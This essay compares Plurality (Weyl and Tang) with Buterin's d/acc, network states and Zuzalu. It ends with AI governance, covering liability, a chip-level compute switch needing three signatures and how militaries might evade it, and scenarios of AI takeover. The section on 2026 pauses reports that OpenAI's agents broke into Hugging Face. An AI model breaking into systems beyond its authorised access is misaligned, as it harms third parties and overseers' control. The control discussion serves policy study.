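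The fraud consultation had a better defense than either tool, although Tang does not describe it as one. The organizers texted invitations to 200,000 random numbers instead of letting anyone join. An attacker with 1,000 phones in a country with 24 million numbers could expect to receive about eight of those texts and, if all eight phones volunteered, about two of the 450 seats. Random selection doesn't protect the later steps, however. Somebody has to run the software that summarizes 45 conversations, and Tang's assurance that AI can now do this "without hallucinating" is too strong. A slanted summary could influence the result more than two seats would.

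The choice of topic is also open to capture. Tang says these consultations work best when the matter is urgent and no single department is solely responsible for it, because such a department usually thinks it already has the answer. That leaves out many of the decisions in which officials or companies have the most to protect. Taiwanese citizens can partly remedy this by gathering 5,000 signatures on the national participation platform, which can force the government to respond to an objection and hold another round.

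## States, new communities and the right to leave

The volunteers of Gov Zero, a movement of Taiwanese programmers, built their own versions of government websites instead of petitioning for changes, and let the government copy them. Tang describes the method in a passage that Buterin quotes in his review. A visitor who changes the letter "o" in an official website's address to a zero reaches a shadow version built from open data. On the shadow budget site, for example, people could discuss any item of spending. Many of these projects became so popular that ministries took over the code, and the official site then looked exactly like the unofficial one.

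Buterin calls this strategy "fork and merge", after two programming terms. Forking a program means copying its code and developing the copy separately, and merging means bringing the changes back into the original.

In Srinivasan's network state, people who dislike the old institutions leave them for good, buy land together and live by their own rules. Buterin explains how this differs from Weyl and Tang's approach with the example of lab-grown meat, which Florida's governor signed a bill to ban in 2024. Srinivasan would ask how the people who want it and the people who want traditional meat can each have their own city. Weyl and Tang would ask how one society can leave both groups free to eat what they like while they keep cooperating on everything else.

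### Working through the state

Fork and merge suits a website because a second one costs little and doesn't interfere with the first. Volunteers can't run a shadow police force or fork a decision that binds everybody, such as a tax rate. The ministry also decides what to merge, and it has good reason to adopt a clearer budget page but much less to adopt a tool that would reduce its powers. Still, officials can't easily claim that something is impossible once a few volunteers have built a working version.

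Weyl and Tang want to reform states, but they don't treat the nation-state as the only unit that counts. Weyl's 2022 essay lists the United States constitution among institutions with pluralist features, because the Senate and the Electoral College give weight to states as well as to population. *Plurality* also advises transnational organizations, social media platforms, businesses and artists, and it accepts that for many people no single nation-state dominates their lives. Buterin has a further reason to look beyond national democracy. About two thirds of the world's inequality is between countries, so a country that became perfectly equal inside its borders would leave most of that inequality in place.

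He also connects the book to Ken Suzuki's *Smooth Society and its Enemies*, which proposes that people should be able to be partial members of an organization, with proportionate benefits and duties. A nurse who lives in one country and works in another might then have a partial vote in each.

Weyl and Tang criticize exit in their account of the libertarian future. They write that libertarians understand social relations in terms of "customers" and "exit", and regard democracy as a failure mode of groups that lack "sufficient alignment and freedom". Their own view of the person suggests why exit is a problem, since somebody who belongs to many groups can't leave a place without damaging her ties to most of them. If she moves away because of a city's school policy, she also loses her choir, her doctor and Sunday lunch with her parents. A community that supplied her home, work, diet and moral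 purpose would resemble the village Simmel describes, where one group largely defines each person.

This is a good argument against leaving as the normal way to settle disagreements, but it is much weaker for someone whose existing ties are the problem, such as a young man whose whole village despises him. He needs a new circle, and a better way of reaching consensus with the old one may not help him much.

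### What Buterin likes and fears in network states

Buterin thought reformers were neglecting people in that position. In *What do I think about network states?* (2022), published nine days after Srinivasan's book, he wrote that inventors of "social technology" had many good ideas for helping people who are already connected reach agreement, but few for *sorting*, which means helping people move closer to others who suit them. The remark predates his review of *Plurality* by two years, but it applies to Polis and to most of the rules that Weyl favors.

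Srinivasan's fuller definition of a network state requires a founder and a cryptocurrency as well as land and recognition. One of his examples is a society without sugar, which would buy apartment buildings and gyms and ban processed food at the border. That society could exist under present laws, but one that ignored the US Food and Drug Administration would need real legal autonomy.

Buterin said he would like to live in the sugar-free community, but he was more interested in new rules. A zone could accept more danger in return for drone deliveries, or replace licenses with compulsory insurance. He also hoped small trials would improve politics, where an idea now has to win a public debate before anyone tests it, which gives good talkers an advantage.

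One of Buterin's four worries was the founder's power. He thinks having one person in charge is fine for something small but terrifying for something huge, and that the freedom to leave doesn't solve this, because people are reluctant to leave a network that everyone else uses. Próspera, a privately run zone in Honduras, promised that once it had 100,000 residents, 51% of them could vote to change anything in its charter or to remove the company that runs it. Buterin wanted residents' influence to grow automatically with the community instead. When he visited some years later, Próspera had about 100 residents.

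Buterin next worried about people who aren't rich. By his count, 42 countries offered visas to digital nomads, people who travel while they work online, and a multimillionaire could buy a second passport. But most of the Rohingya, a persecuted minority in Myanmar, had no way into Europe or the United States. Leaving only protects people if somebody lets them in, and he wrote that he saw no answer except ordinary political campaigns for looser immigration laws.

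Buterin also feared that exit would leave free countries defenseless. The economics writer Noah Smith had argued after Russia's invasion of Ukraine that anyone who fled a collapsing America for Estonia or Singapore would soon live under Russian or Chinese power. Buterin imagined a world in which people in free societies get used to leaving, while centralized societies censor the impulse to leave, demand loyalty and attack. His Swiss example from d/acc supports the same point, since the mountains protected people who stayed.

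The last worry was that a hundred lightly regulated laboratories would make dangerous research harder to stop. Buterin suggested that network states could help develop air filters, far-UVC light, early detection of disease and rapid vaccines. The essay therefore contained much of d/acc's biology program more than a year before he named d/acc, as a response to a weakness in exit politics. He didn't think these defenses were enough and wanted countries to keep cooperating on bans, for example on autonomous killer drones, so he opposed giving network states absolute sovereignty.

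His most original proposal was for a network state to reserve some of its votes, perhaps 20%, for randomly chosen residents of the host country. If those residents all opposed a plan, it would need more than 62.5% of the members' votes to pass. This would give the host country some protection without requiring detailed rules in advance, though a united membership could still outvote the residents.

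### Two months in Montenegro

By then Buterin thought the discussion had been theoretical for too long. Programmers already lived together in "hacker houses" for months, but usually only ten or twenty at a time. Conferences brought thousands together for a week. In *Why I Built Zuzalu*, Buterin (2023) says he wanted something in between, with 200 people for two months. Zuzalu ran from 25 March to 25 May 2023 at a resort on the coast of Montenegro. Buterin paid for a substantial part of it, according to Lifespan.io's *Vitalik Buterin Exclusive Interview*.

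A team of four, which later grew to about eight, rented a hundred apartments cheaply in the off-season. About a dozen people could invite others, and the team also circulated an application form. Most residents came from the Ethereum community. Others came from longevity research, the European "rationalists" (a movement for better reasoning) and groups interested in founding new societies. No more than a third of the residents came from any one country.

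The organizers provided a healthy breakfast, a meeting room that any resident could book, and Zupass, an app that used zero-knowledge proofs to show that someone was a resident without revealing which one. Zupass improved quickly because its users lived alongside its programmers. Residents added other activities, such as morning cold plunges, cooking groups and karaoke.

People came to Zuzalu and enjoyed it, but they were an unusual group. Many were young, about a third were already digital nomads, and the few families with children stayed only a few days. Subsidies brought in people without much money, though Buterin admitted that even they were well connected. He saw exit as a limited political force. Less than 1% of Russia's population had left since the invasion of Ukraine, so he doubted that many people anywhere would move for the sake of an idea.

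Zuzalu produced almost no evidence about government. Nobody considered running it as a DAO, which Buterin put down to its small size or short life. A core team organized it and Buterin funded much of it, so it relied on founders about as heavily as the network states he had criticized, though unlike with those states, everyone knew when it would end.

### When leaving becomes expensive

Zuzalu's successors include ShanhaiWoo, 4seas in Chiang Mai, Thailand, the longevity-focused Vitalia, and Edge City, whose villages tried plural money. In *Let a thousand societies bloom* (2025), Buterin reports that Edge City apparently can now cover its own costs. But he noticed that these projects tended to lose interest in two of the movement's original aims, new forms of government and legal autonomy.

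He thinks that makes sense for short gatherings, which can rely on "forking as governance". A founder or a small team makes the decisions, and anyone unhappy with them can start a rival version. Vitalia has already split in two. The method works because participants have little to lose, since they haven't bought a house or enrolled a child in a school.

Buterin saw temporary villages become shorter, smaller and more alike, until they were close to being ordinary conferences. He now recommends permanent *hubs*, where a community can shape its buildings, food and habits over many years. Hubs need not be large. Longyearbyen, in the Norwegian Arctic, has a hospital, a school and about ten restaurants for 2,600 people. In Próspera, he found only one restaurant within walking distance of where he stayed.

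A school and a hospital also make a place harder to leave. A couple who dislike a hub's founder can't easily leave to start a rival hub if their daughter attends the only school there, so they need a say in how he runs it. Permanent communities will therefore need the kind of governance tools that Weyl and Tang work on, and Buterin expects these communities to return to the subject of governance. He hopes that AI can spare voters from following every issue and that zero-knowledge proofs can protect them from bribes and social pressure.

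The Global Governance Programme's *Building and sustaining new network sovereignties*, from the European University Institute, discusses the same projects and finds a tension in them between community and liberation. Buterin wrote in his 2022 essay that the religious communes that lasted longest were those that demanded most of their members. If he is right, the tension is sharper, because the communities most likely to survive are also those where the right to leave is hardest to use.

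Buterin expects zones, areas with their own rules inside an existing country, to be far more common than new countries, because governments almost never give up land. A zone can also give its host country money, as Próspera does with 12% of its tax revenue. One experiment there replaces many regulations with insurance. People may do what they like if an insurer with enough capital agrees to cover any harm, so insurers have to set sensible conditions or lose money. The idea depends on insurers competing for customers, but when Buterin wrote, Próspera had only one insurer, which the zone itself ran.

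He also suggests collective visas. A government would approve a community, which would then submit a list of 100 to 1,000 people for automatic admission. This partly addresses his old worry about people held back by their passports, since a talented Indian programmer could get in as easily as a Singaporean. It would do little for a Rohingya farmer, because a community would first have to choose him.

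### A scam filter with separate switches

Exit can also mean something much smaller than moving house. About two weeks after Florida's governor signed the ban on lab-grown meat, Google announced that Android phones would analyze calls as they happened and warn users who seemed to be talking to a scammer. The analysis would run entirely on the phone, without sending personal data elsewhere or reporting anyone to the police. Buterin thought this was exactly the kind of technology he had called for in d/acc.

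Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the encrypted messaging app Signal, objected. In Buterin's summary, she feared the feature would lead to more oppressive ones. Keeping the data on the phone doesn't remove this danger. Once a phone can listen to a conversation and classify it, whoever controls the software can update it to listen for other things or to report people instead of only giving warnings.

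Weyl prefers a Taiwanese app called Message Checker, which examines the notifications of incoming messages. Users can turn on separate filters for suspicious links, cryptocurrency addresses and rumors. All the filters come from one company, but Buterin would rather have phones offer an open market of filters from businesses and nonprofits. He calls the principle *granular freedom of exit*, meaning that people can refuse one part of a service and keep the rest.

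Suppose the operator adds a filter that marks information about transgender care as dangerous. With a single switch for everything, a user must accept the new filter or lose her protection from fraud, and many people would accept it. With separate switches, she can leave that filter off and still get warnings about fake banks. The operator gains less from adding a political filter, because the people it targets can refuse it and keep their other protections.

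Companies rarely offer granular exit on their own. Buterin points to software lock-in, where a supplier makes it hard for customers to switch, and says that "meta-institutions" must encourage other institutions to respect granular exit. He doesn't say what these meta-institutions would be. At a minimum, a phone maker would have to keep the filters separate, let other suppliers offer theirs and not punish users who decline one. Otherwise it could technically comply while making the phone's best features depend on the unwanted filter.

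The rules may also have to reach beyond the phone, because a bank could refuse to compensate a fraud victim who had turned a filter off. Buterin mentions a similar argument by the writer Roko Mijic, who defended Florida's ban on the grounds that once society allows something new, it reorganizes around it, and life gets harder for people who refuse to take part. Sweden's central bank, for example, worries that digital payments have made cash difficult to use. Mijic's argument is a poor reason to ban a food, but it shows that a right to refuse can become worthless even if nobody abolishes it.

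Granular exit works well for scam filters because a person who turns one off mostly risks her own savings. It works less well for air filtering, since the owner of a crowded hall who refuses it endangers everyone who comes in. Taiwan's rules on fake advertisements would fail for a similar reason if Facebook could opt out of them.

### Reform the center or route around it

Usually only a state, or a group of states, is strong enough to enforce a rule against Google. But a state is also the body most able to make a filter compulsory, so d/acc's main objection to central control, that the center is often the source of the danger, applies to the state as well as to Google. Buterin uses his Covid examples to argue that things go badly when everyone depends on one authority's judgment. Tang's experience in Taiwan suggests that an authority can accept corrections from people outside it.

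Both kinds of evidence are selective, since Buterin picked cases in which central bodies failed and Tang reports cases in which ministries listened. Gov Zero could succeed because the Taiwanese state published data and let volunteers compete with its websites. A dictatorship would more likely block the sites and arrest the volunteers, who would then need a way out of the country. By Buterin's own account, they could leave only if another state took them in. Fork-and-merge and exit therefore both depend on some states being decent, though exit depends on the state that receives people.

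In his December 2025 essay, Buterin calls himself a pluralist, meaning that when people disagree, he prefers to let both versions exist somewhere and have people choose freely between them. In his earlier review he had described Plurality as more ambitious, because it also tries to benefit from the differences by building institutions in which groups cooperate. Yet he now starts from nearly the same diagnosis as Weyl and Tang. He repeats the complaint that modern society has too little between individuals and very powerful large bodies, and adds that this makes it easier for a dictator to take over.

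In the essay, Buterin also argues that governments, companies and popular movements should limit one another. He attributes to part of Silicon Valley's right a strategy he deeply fears, which is to take over the government instead of avoiding it. Companies and the state would then act together against everyone else. Ideas from long essays and podcasts would go straight into government policy, backed by a large online following that had never seen them tried. He would rather have ambitious people build small communities, where they have to attract residents and soon find out what doesn't work.

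He says that in his experience people who start working on new communities become visibly less interested in taking over countries. He gives no count, and people who choose to build a village may already have cared less about national power. One possible counterexample in his own essay is Praxis, a project that promised a new Mediterranean renaissance. He writes that it mostly held parties in expensive American cities and then seems to have turned to promoting American military strength.

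Weyl and Tang could accept most of this and still ask how the rest of the country benefits. With fork and merge, the benefits can spread because the ministry's own users can see the better website and ask for it. In 2022 Buterin hoped that countries would copy the policies of successful network states. That would be a merge on a larger scale, but distance makes it less likely. Próspera might show that compulsory insurance works better than licenses without most Hondurans ever seeing it work.

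## Advanced AI: central control, pauses and unequal growth

People who dislike a town's rules can sometimes move away, and volunteers can sometimes show a ministry a better website, but neither remedy does much about an AI system that a few people build and that affects everyone. Weyl and Tang want to prevent AI from becoming a single system that governs from above. Buterin shares that aim, but he also prepares for the possibility of an AI that nobody controls, and in an emergency he would accept measures that closely resemble central control.

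### The race to do without people

In December 2021 Weyl and six other researchers published *How AI Fails Us*, a critique of the AI industry (Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues, 2021). They examined the stated goals of OpenAI, DeepMind and Facebook's AI laboratory and found that all three aimed to build machines that outperform people and work without them. They argued that this goal concentrates money and decision-making in a small group of engineers, whether or not anyone intends it.

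If a laboratory wants to show that a machine is intelligent by itself, every person who helps the machine weakens the demonstration, so the laboratory spends more on the machine and involves fewer people. One example is GPT-3, an early large language model. Microsoft put $1 billion into it through OpenAI in a single year, when OpenAI had about 150 employees, or nearly $7 million per employee. Gosplan, the Soviet planning agency, reportedly had roughly the same ratio of investment to staff in 1975. The comparison is rough, since Gosplan planned a whole economy and OpenAI was spending one large investment.

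Siddarth and colleagues didn't object to the techniques themselves and thought many of them useful. They wanted funders to support many projects that help people work together, with Wikipedia and Taiwan's digital democracy as models. They called this "an ecology rather than an eschatology", meaning a growing variety of technologies instead of a race toward the day when machines surpass people.

They also called the industry's plan unproductive, citing the same productivity slowdown that *Plurality* later did. The slowdown is weak evidence about language models, which few people used at work in 2021. Tang's argument no longer depends on AI being a disappointment. In a talk at Oxford in March 2026, Tang called a single general system above society one of the most dangerous ideas in technology, because it might succeed. Tang argued that if AI made every decision for people, even wisely, they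 would lose the ability to govern themselves, and compared this to sending a robot to the gym and expecting your own muscles to grow. This argument is stronger than the one about productivity because it becomes more serious as AI improves.

### Many small systems

Tang's alternative takes its name from the *kami*, spirits that in Japanese tradition belong to a particular place, such as a river or a grove. A school, a clinic and a trade union would each have its own AI, which its members could inspect, challenge and replace. Tang (2026) sums up the idea as "AI on tap, not on top". Tang has carried such an AI on a small computer that worked on a plane without an internet connection.

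With Caroline Green at Oxford, Tang turned this into six principles called the "6-Pack of Care". A community should notice people whom institutions overlook, make somebody responsible for an AI system, check that it works, and let the people it harms force a repair. Systems should cooperate under open standards that leave people free to switch. Every system must be able to hand over its work or shut down.

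In *Reframing Impact*, Tang (2026) warns that a country can own its data and its machines and still give up "the sovereignty of alignment", the power to decide what values the AI follows. Tang's essay *AI Alignment Cannot Be Top-Down* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that citizens should make that decision instead of companies. One tool for this is gpt-oss-safeguard, a model that OpenAI released with help from ROOST, a safety project Tang helped launch. With it, a community writes its own code of conduct in plain language and can rewrite it when its values change.

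Tang also has some evidence that people want such a say. On a platform called Habermolt, each participant teaches an AI agent their views, and the agents look for positions that most of them can accept. About 85% preferred aligning AI through democratic processes to aligning it with a fixed set of values. But people who join a deliberation platform probably already like deliberation, and an agent may misrepresent its owner's views.

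A more basic objection from AI safety researchers is that AIs with limited aims are not in a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which nobody gains by changing strategy alone. One reader raised this after Tang posted the notes of a talk at DeepMind, arguing that a group of AIs that drops its limits gets a huge advantage over the rest. In *Plurality & 6pack.care*, Tang accepted this for a world in which attack is easier than defense. Tang's answer was "the d/acc move", making defense easier until limited and cooperative systems can hold their own.

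Plurality's plan for AI therefore depends on d/acc succeeding. The University of Oxford's *Civic AI* page describes the sixth principle as "accelerating decentralized democratic defense as AI advances", which is nearly the full name of Buterin's program.

Another reader complained that the six principles assume the AIs already obey. Tang replied that the principles deal with keeping the peace among many loyal AIs, which is a different problem from making one AI loyal. Tang does hope that tight limits on each system's scope, budget and speed will leave it little room to seek power, but the limits work only on systems whose builders accept them.

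### Tools first, then a merger

Buterin agrees that people should build AI as a tool, and wrote in January 2025 that developers should prefer tools to highly autonomous agents for now. Later, virtual reality, sensors that read muscle signals and brain-computer interfaces would make the exchange between a person and an AI faster and closer. He hopes the eventual superintelligence will be a tight combination of people and machines.

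His reason is a fear of lasting human disempowerment, in which people may survive but no longer decide anything important. Spreading AI widely doesn't remove this danger. If a million people each own a powerful autonomous agent, no single group can rule the others, but the agents together may still end up in control. By contrast, a tool that keeps returning to its user for instructions won't cause a catastrophe unless the user wants one.

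However, requiring a person to approve every step slows the work, so a company that lets its agents act alone can undercut one that doesn't. Better interfaces would shorten the delay, but the person would still be slower than the machine. In January 2026 Liron Shapira, who hosts a show about the risk of human extinction from AI, was already citing Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, as a system that works independently for longer and longer.

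The two programs differ more over the goal than over the tools. Weyl and his coauthors said that many of them doubted "general intelligence" was a well-defined goal. Tang told Shapira on Doom Debates (2026) that the superintelligence people need already exists in human collaboration. Tang agreed that machines will far exceed today's humans, but expects communities to grow wiser along with them. Buterin expects a new kind of mind and wants people to be part of it. Both programs include brain interfaces. Buterin notes that these could carry thoughts from one person through a machine to another, a hope also expressed in *Plurality*.

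### If there are only a few years left

Buterin says the most convincing criticism of his 2023 essay came from people who work on AI safety. They argued that the world could build all the filters, vaccines and secure computers he proposed if it had half a century to prepare, but that AI might match people at most kinds of work in three years and far surpass them three years later. In that case, they said, speeding up good technology would not be enough, and governments would also have to slow dangerous technology with laws that would anger powerful people.

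Buterin admitted that he had offered only vague appeals for this, asking people not to build risky forms of superintelligence. He thought superintelligence might be five years away or fifty, so he asked which rules he would support if it were five.

The same criticism applies to Tang, who expects AI to cause small disasters before large ones, so that societies can learn from them. Taiwan learned from SARS, and reported only seven deaths in the first year of Covid. Shapira replied that this would work if humanity had a hundred years for trial and error. If an AI improved itself over a few days, societies might not have time to learn from a small disaster first.

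Tang won't estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe and calls the probability "Not a Number". Tang treats risk as capability divided by visibility. Researchers can't reliably interpret what happens inside today's leading models, so the divisor is close to zero and the result has no meaningful value. Shapira pointed out that Tang was willing to give roughly a 50% chance that nuclear war will halve the world's population by 2100, and asked why Tang couldn't at least put an AI catastrophe above 1%. The criticism is fair, because a government has to decide whether to act before it understands the danger, and a range from 0 to 100% doesn't help it decide.

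Tang stands by a 2023 statement, signed by many heads of AI companies, that ranks the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Tang also wants to require developers to switch to designs whose inner workings people can inspect before they deploy. Taken literally, this rule would keep most of today's leading models off the market, so it would be stricter in normal times than anything Buterin proposes.

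Tang likes the Montreal Protocol, which protected the ozone layer, as a model for the transition. Governments set a date after which nobody could make the harmful refrigerators, although no replacement was ready. Such a rule gives companies years to adapt, and Shapira objects that there may not be that much time.

Tang has treated a general slowdown partly as a matter for the public. According to a *Time* profile, participants in Tang's assemblies had to say whether they agreed that governments should slow AI development. In a conversation with the technology critic Tristan Harris, published by Taiwan's digital ministry, moda, Tang compared those who want a "race to safety" and those who want to "shut it all down" to the advocates of open source and free software, who have different ultimate aims but do the same things in the short term. The comparison is useful for building a coalition,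 but it gives a government no criterion for when to stop a training run.

### Who should pay for the damage

Buterin first discussed SB-1047, a California bill that he considered the main AI regulation proposed in 2024 and that the governor vetoed that September. The bill would have made developers test a model for safety before release if it cost more than $100 million to train, or more than $10 million to adapt from an existing one. It would also have made them liable if they took too little care. Critics called it a threat to open source, but Buterin disagreed because the cost thresholds were so high that even Meta's Llama 3 probably fell below them.

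His own objection was that lawmakers had designed the bill around the AI of that moment. The Chinese company DeepSeek then trained v3, a leading model, for only about $6 million. Newer models such as OpenAI's o1 also used a larger share of their computing power for answering questions rather than training. A limit based on training cost would not account for either change.

Buterin also thought that if a superintelligence destroyed the world, a military would most likely be responsible. Militaries have taken frightening risks with biological research, and they make mistakes. Yet governments usually exempt their militaries, and the companies that work closely with them, from safety rules.

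Buterin therefore began with legal liability, which lets people sue for damage they suffer. This doesn't cover armies either, but a court can apply it to any technology, so it won't go out of date as a spending limit does. He would put liability first on users, because they decide what the AI does. Users would then want AI that reliably follows their instructions, and developers would have to supply it. He also worries that liability on developers alone would lead them to keep their models secret, check every customer's identity or refuse to serve whole regions.

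Holding users liable doesn't work when they have no money or can't be found. Buterin answers that the average customer is neither poor nor anonymous, so developers would still need to reassure customers. He concedes that somebody with money must have a reason to be careful, and would also hold developers and deployers (the companies that offer AI as a service) liable. He thinks of this liability as a tax on control. People may build things they don't control, but those who keep control must use part of it, perhaps 20%, for public purposes.

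His most unusual idea is to make owners pay when an AI hijacks their equipment to cause a catastrophe. If an AI broke into a laboratory and used its machines to make a virus, the laboratory would share the cost, even though it is also a victim. The laboratory knows its own machines and can secure them, whereas the people who catch the virus cannot. Small clinics and schools would probably need insurance, and their insurers would have to know what counts as good security.

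Liability is also a weaker defense against the civilization-ending disasters Buterin fears than against smaller harms such as a hacked hospital, because a company can lose only what it owns. If a disaster costs $10 trillion and the company responsible is worth $100 billion, the threat of a lawsuit reflects 1% of the harm.

Buterin cites Taiwan's law on fake advertisements, the best-known product of Tang's consultations, as his example of liability used for defense. In the Oxford talk, Tang reported that scam ads impersonating people fell 94% within a year, and credited this to giving citizens a voice instead of building a smarter filter. But Tang also told Shapira that anyone placing an ad aimed at Taiwan now has to prove their identity, and that most scammers stop there. The citizens' discussions explain why parliament passed the rule so easily, but the identity check is the likelier reason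 for the drop. An AI system also recognizes familiar scams and checks with the celebrity in the ad whether it is genuine, so people mostly need to report new kinds of scam.

### A switch that needs three signatures

If liability proved too weak, Buterin would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for one or two years at a critical moment. He thinks a year of treating the danger like a war could be worth a hundred years of complacent work. Leaving a runaway AI with 10 to 100 times less computing power could also decide whether people can stop it in a fast struggle.

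Factories would put a secure component into every new AI chip meant for industrial use. The chip would keep running only if three major international bodies, at least one with no military ties, each signed off every week. The same signatures would work on every device, so the bodies could not keep one country's machines running while turning off another's. If any of them refused to sign, all the machines would stop within about a week.

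Buterin aims for less than 100% because the scheme would leave out consumer hardware. He expects that people would resist extending it to their laptops because they would have to fetch a signature every week. Inspectors could check data centers at random. He argues that developers would lose very little until an emergency came.

It is hard to call this decentralized, because three organizations could stop most of the world's AI, and somebody would have to choose them and make every chip factory comply. That fits poorly with d/acc's own objection to central control.

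Still, the three bodies would have much less power than an agency that licenses AI companies. They couldn't decide who may use AI, monitor how people use it or make exceptions for favorites. Buterin contrasts this with Leopold Aschenbrenner's plan for the United States to race to a decisive lead and then force China to accept limits. Buterin thinks that plan could combine the flaws of an arms race with those of centralization, and would rather limit everyone equally.

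The bodies would also have to be independent, for the reason Weyl gives about voters. Suppose each has a 60% chance of recognizing a real danger and refusing to sign. If they judge separately, the chance that at least one refuses is about 94%. If all three follow the same few governments, it remains 60%. Independence also makes false alarms more common. If each body had a 2% chance of wrongly stopping the machines in a given year, three independent ones would do so in about 6% of years.

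An all-or-nothing switch would stop defenders too. Scientists designing a vaccine and companies looking for security holes might lose their computers when they needed them most. Any of the three bodies could also threaten to withhold its signature unless it got something in return. As the economy came to depend more on AI, this threat would become more powerful, and reluctance to use the switch for its intended purpose would grow.

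Military use is still the scheme's weak point. Buterin says that a hardware lock is harder to waive for a favored user than a law is. But a government that controls a chip factory could order chips without the lock, and random inspections would find them only if the army let inspectors into its data centers. The scheme is a narrow but centralized safety regime, and it would fit d/acc's demand for decentralization only if rival powers controlled the switch independently of one another.

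Buterin treats both liability and the switch as temporary. He expects that a laptop will be able to do whatever a supercomputer can do today in about five years, and his switch doesn't cover laptops. He would use the extra time to build the defenses d/acc already recommends. An AI that tried to take over might hack computers, release a plague or persuade people to trust it and distrust each other, and he has a domain of defense for each. Shapira is not reassured, and told Buterin that an island caught in a struggle between superintelligences could no more protect itself than a person could by wearing a hard hat.

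### Voluntary pauses in 2026

By the autumn of 2026 AI companies had begun to pause on their own. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September "We Must Pace the Frontier", by Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators inside the laboratories and for cooperation among companies and countries. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed, according to the news agency ANI. On 29 September President Trump and six technology companies signed an accord that promises internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is not legally enforceable, and the Associated Press reported that Trump described it as a way for the companies to "self-police".

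These events came after the proposals described above. A company that pauses alone decides when the danger has passed, and it has a reason to decide quickly because its rivals are still working. Under Buterin's scheme the rivals would stop too. The accord also lacks the liability he relies on, so a company that broke it might be embarrassed but could not be sued under it. By Tang's standard the accord leaves out the people AI will affect, since its signatories are executives and a president.

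Shapira finds Buterin too hopeful, but some opponents think his program is too cautious. In March 2026 he debated Guillaume Verdon, who runs the company Extropic and promotes effective accelerationism under the name Beff Jezos. The debate was hosted by the venture capital firm of Marc Andreessen, whose manifesto Buterin had answered in 2023. The a16z crypto show's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* presents Verdon as wanting to push progress as fast as possible, and Buterin as wanting to accelerate more carefully to avoid concentrated power and loss of control. They also discussed whether anyone can steer acceleration, whether to slow AI down, and whether crypto could help humans and AIs trust each other.

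### How a small lead becomes dominance

Buterin is cautious about AI but has very large hopes for the future. Besides its 10% gain in output, *Plurality* aims to add a percentage point to the growth rate. Buterin calls such goals ambitious for the next ten years, but he wants "a future that is 10000x better than the present". He illustrates the difference with two museums of the future. The one in Tokyo showed business cards in Braille and robots that guide people with disabilities, but he would like blind people to see again, and he admired the museum in Dubai for its greater ambition.

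Output is only a rough measure of how good a future is, but an economy growing at 3% a year would take about 310 years to become 10,000 times larger, or about 235 years with the extra point of growth. Buterin's future therefore needs a much sharper acceleration than the book plans for, and he recognizes that this could destroy the variety that Weyl and Tang want to protect.

A country that starts 10% ahead stays 10% ahead under ordinary exponential growth, but its lead widens under super-exponential growth, where the growth rate keeps rising. Suppose an economy of size 1 grows at 10% a year, one of size 2 at 20%, and so on. If one country starts at 1 and its neighbor at 1.1, after nine years the first has reached 10 and the neighbor 110. The neighbor is then eleven times as large, and soon it can ignore everyone else.

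Buterin admits that growth and variety have conflicted before. In the eighteenth century, extended families and trade guilds gave people many centers of loyalty, but the Industrial Revolution's economies of scale displaced them. He thinks Plurality can do better because it has quadratic funding and partial ownership as tools for handling increasing returns. Someone who built something very powerful would own only part of it, and he hopes such rules would ensure that everyone benefits from growth.

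Buterin doesn't say how much people would have to share, but we can make a rough estimate from the example of the two countries. When a country's growth rate rises in proportion to its size, the gap between two nearly equal countries grows twice as fast, in percentage terms, as the countries do. If everyone put half of all new growth into a pool and divided it equally, the gap would grow half as fast, so a 10% lead would stay at about 10%. Sharing less would delay dominance but not prevent it. If growth rates rose more than in proportion to size, people would have to share more than half.

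The public's share is also half in Weyl and Tang's example of the taxed building, so the idea isn't absurd. But a city can tax a building because the building can't leave. No government can collect half of the growth of both the United States and China, and an AI company could move its profits or its computers to a country that taxes less. Tang's local AIs would face the same pressure. Tang admits that they would be less efficient than one system ruling everything, and when growth feeds on itself, a small loss of efficiency can determine whether a system leads or disappears.

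Buterin also applies shared ownership to deliberately changing the climate. Scientists might one day cool the planet by several degrees by spraying salts into the air, and he expects that a few powerful countries would decide for everybody. He would like many countries to own parts of the environment in common, perhaps with bodies that represent nature or future generations. This may be easier than sharing the gains from AI, because one country's cooling changes its neighbors' weather, so they have a reason to demand a say.

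AI gives governments less opportunity to demand a share of what companies build. They can do so while a company's lead is small, because it still depends on other people's chips, customers and laws. Once the company is a hundred times stronger, governments could only request a share.
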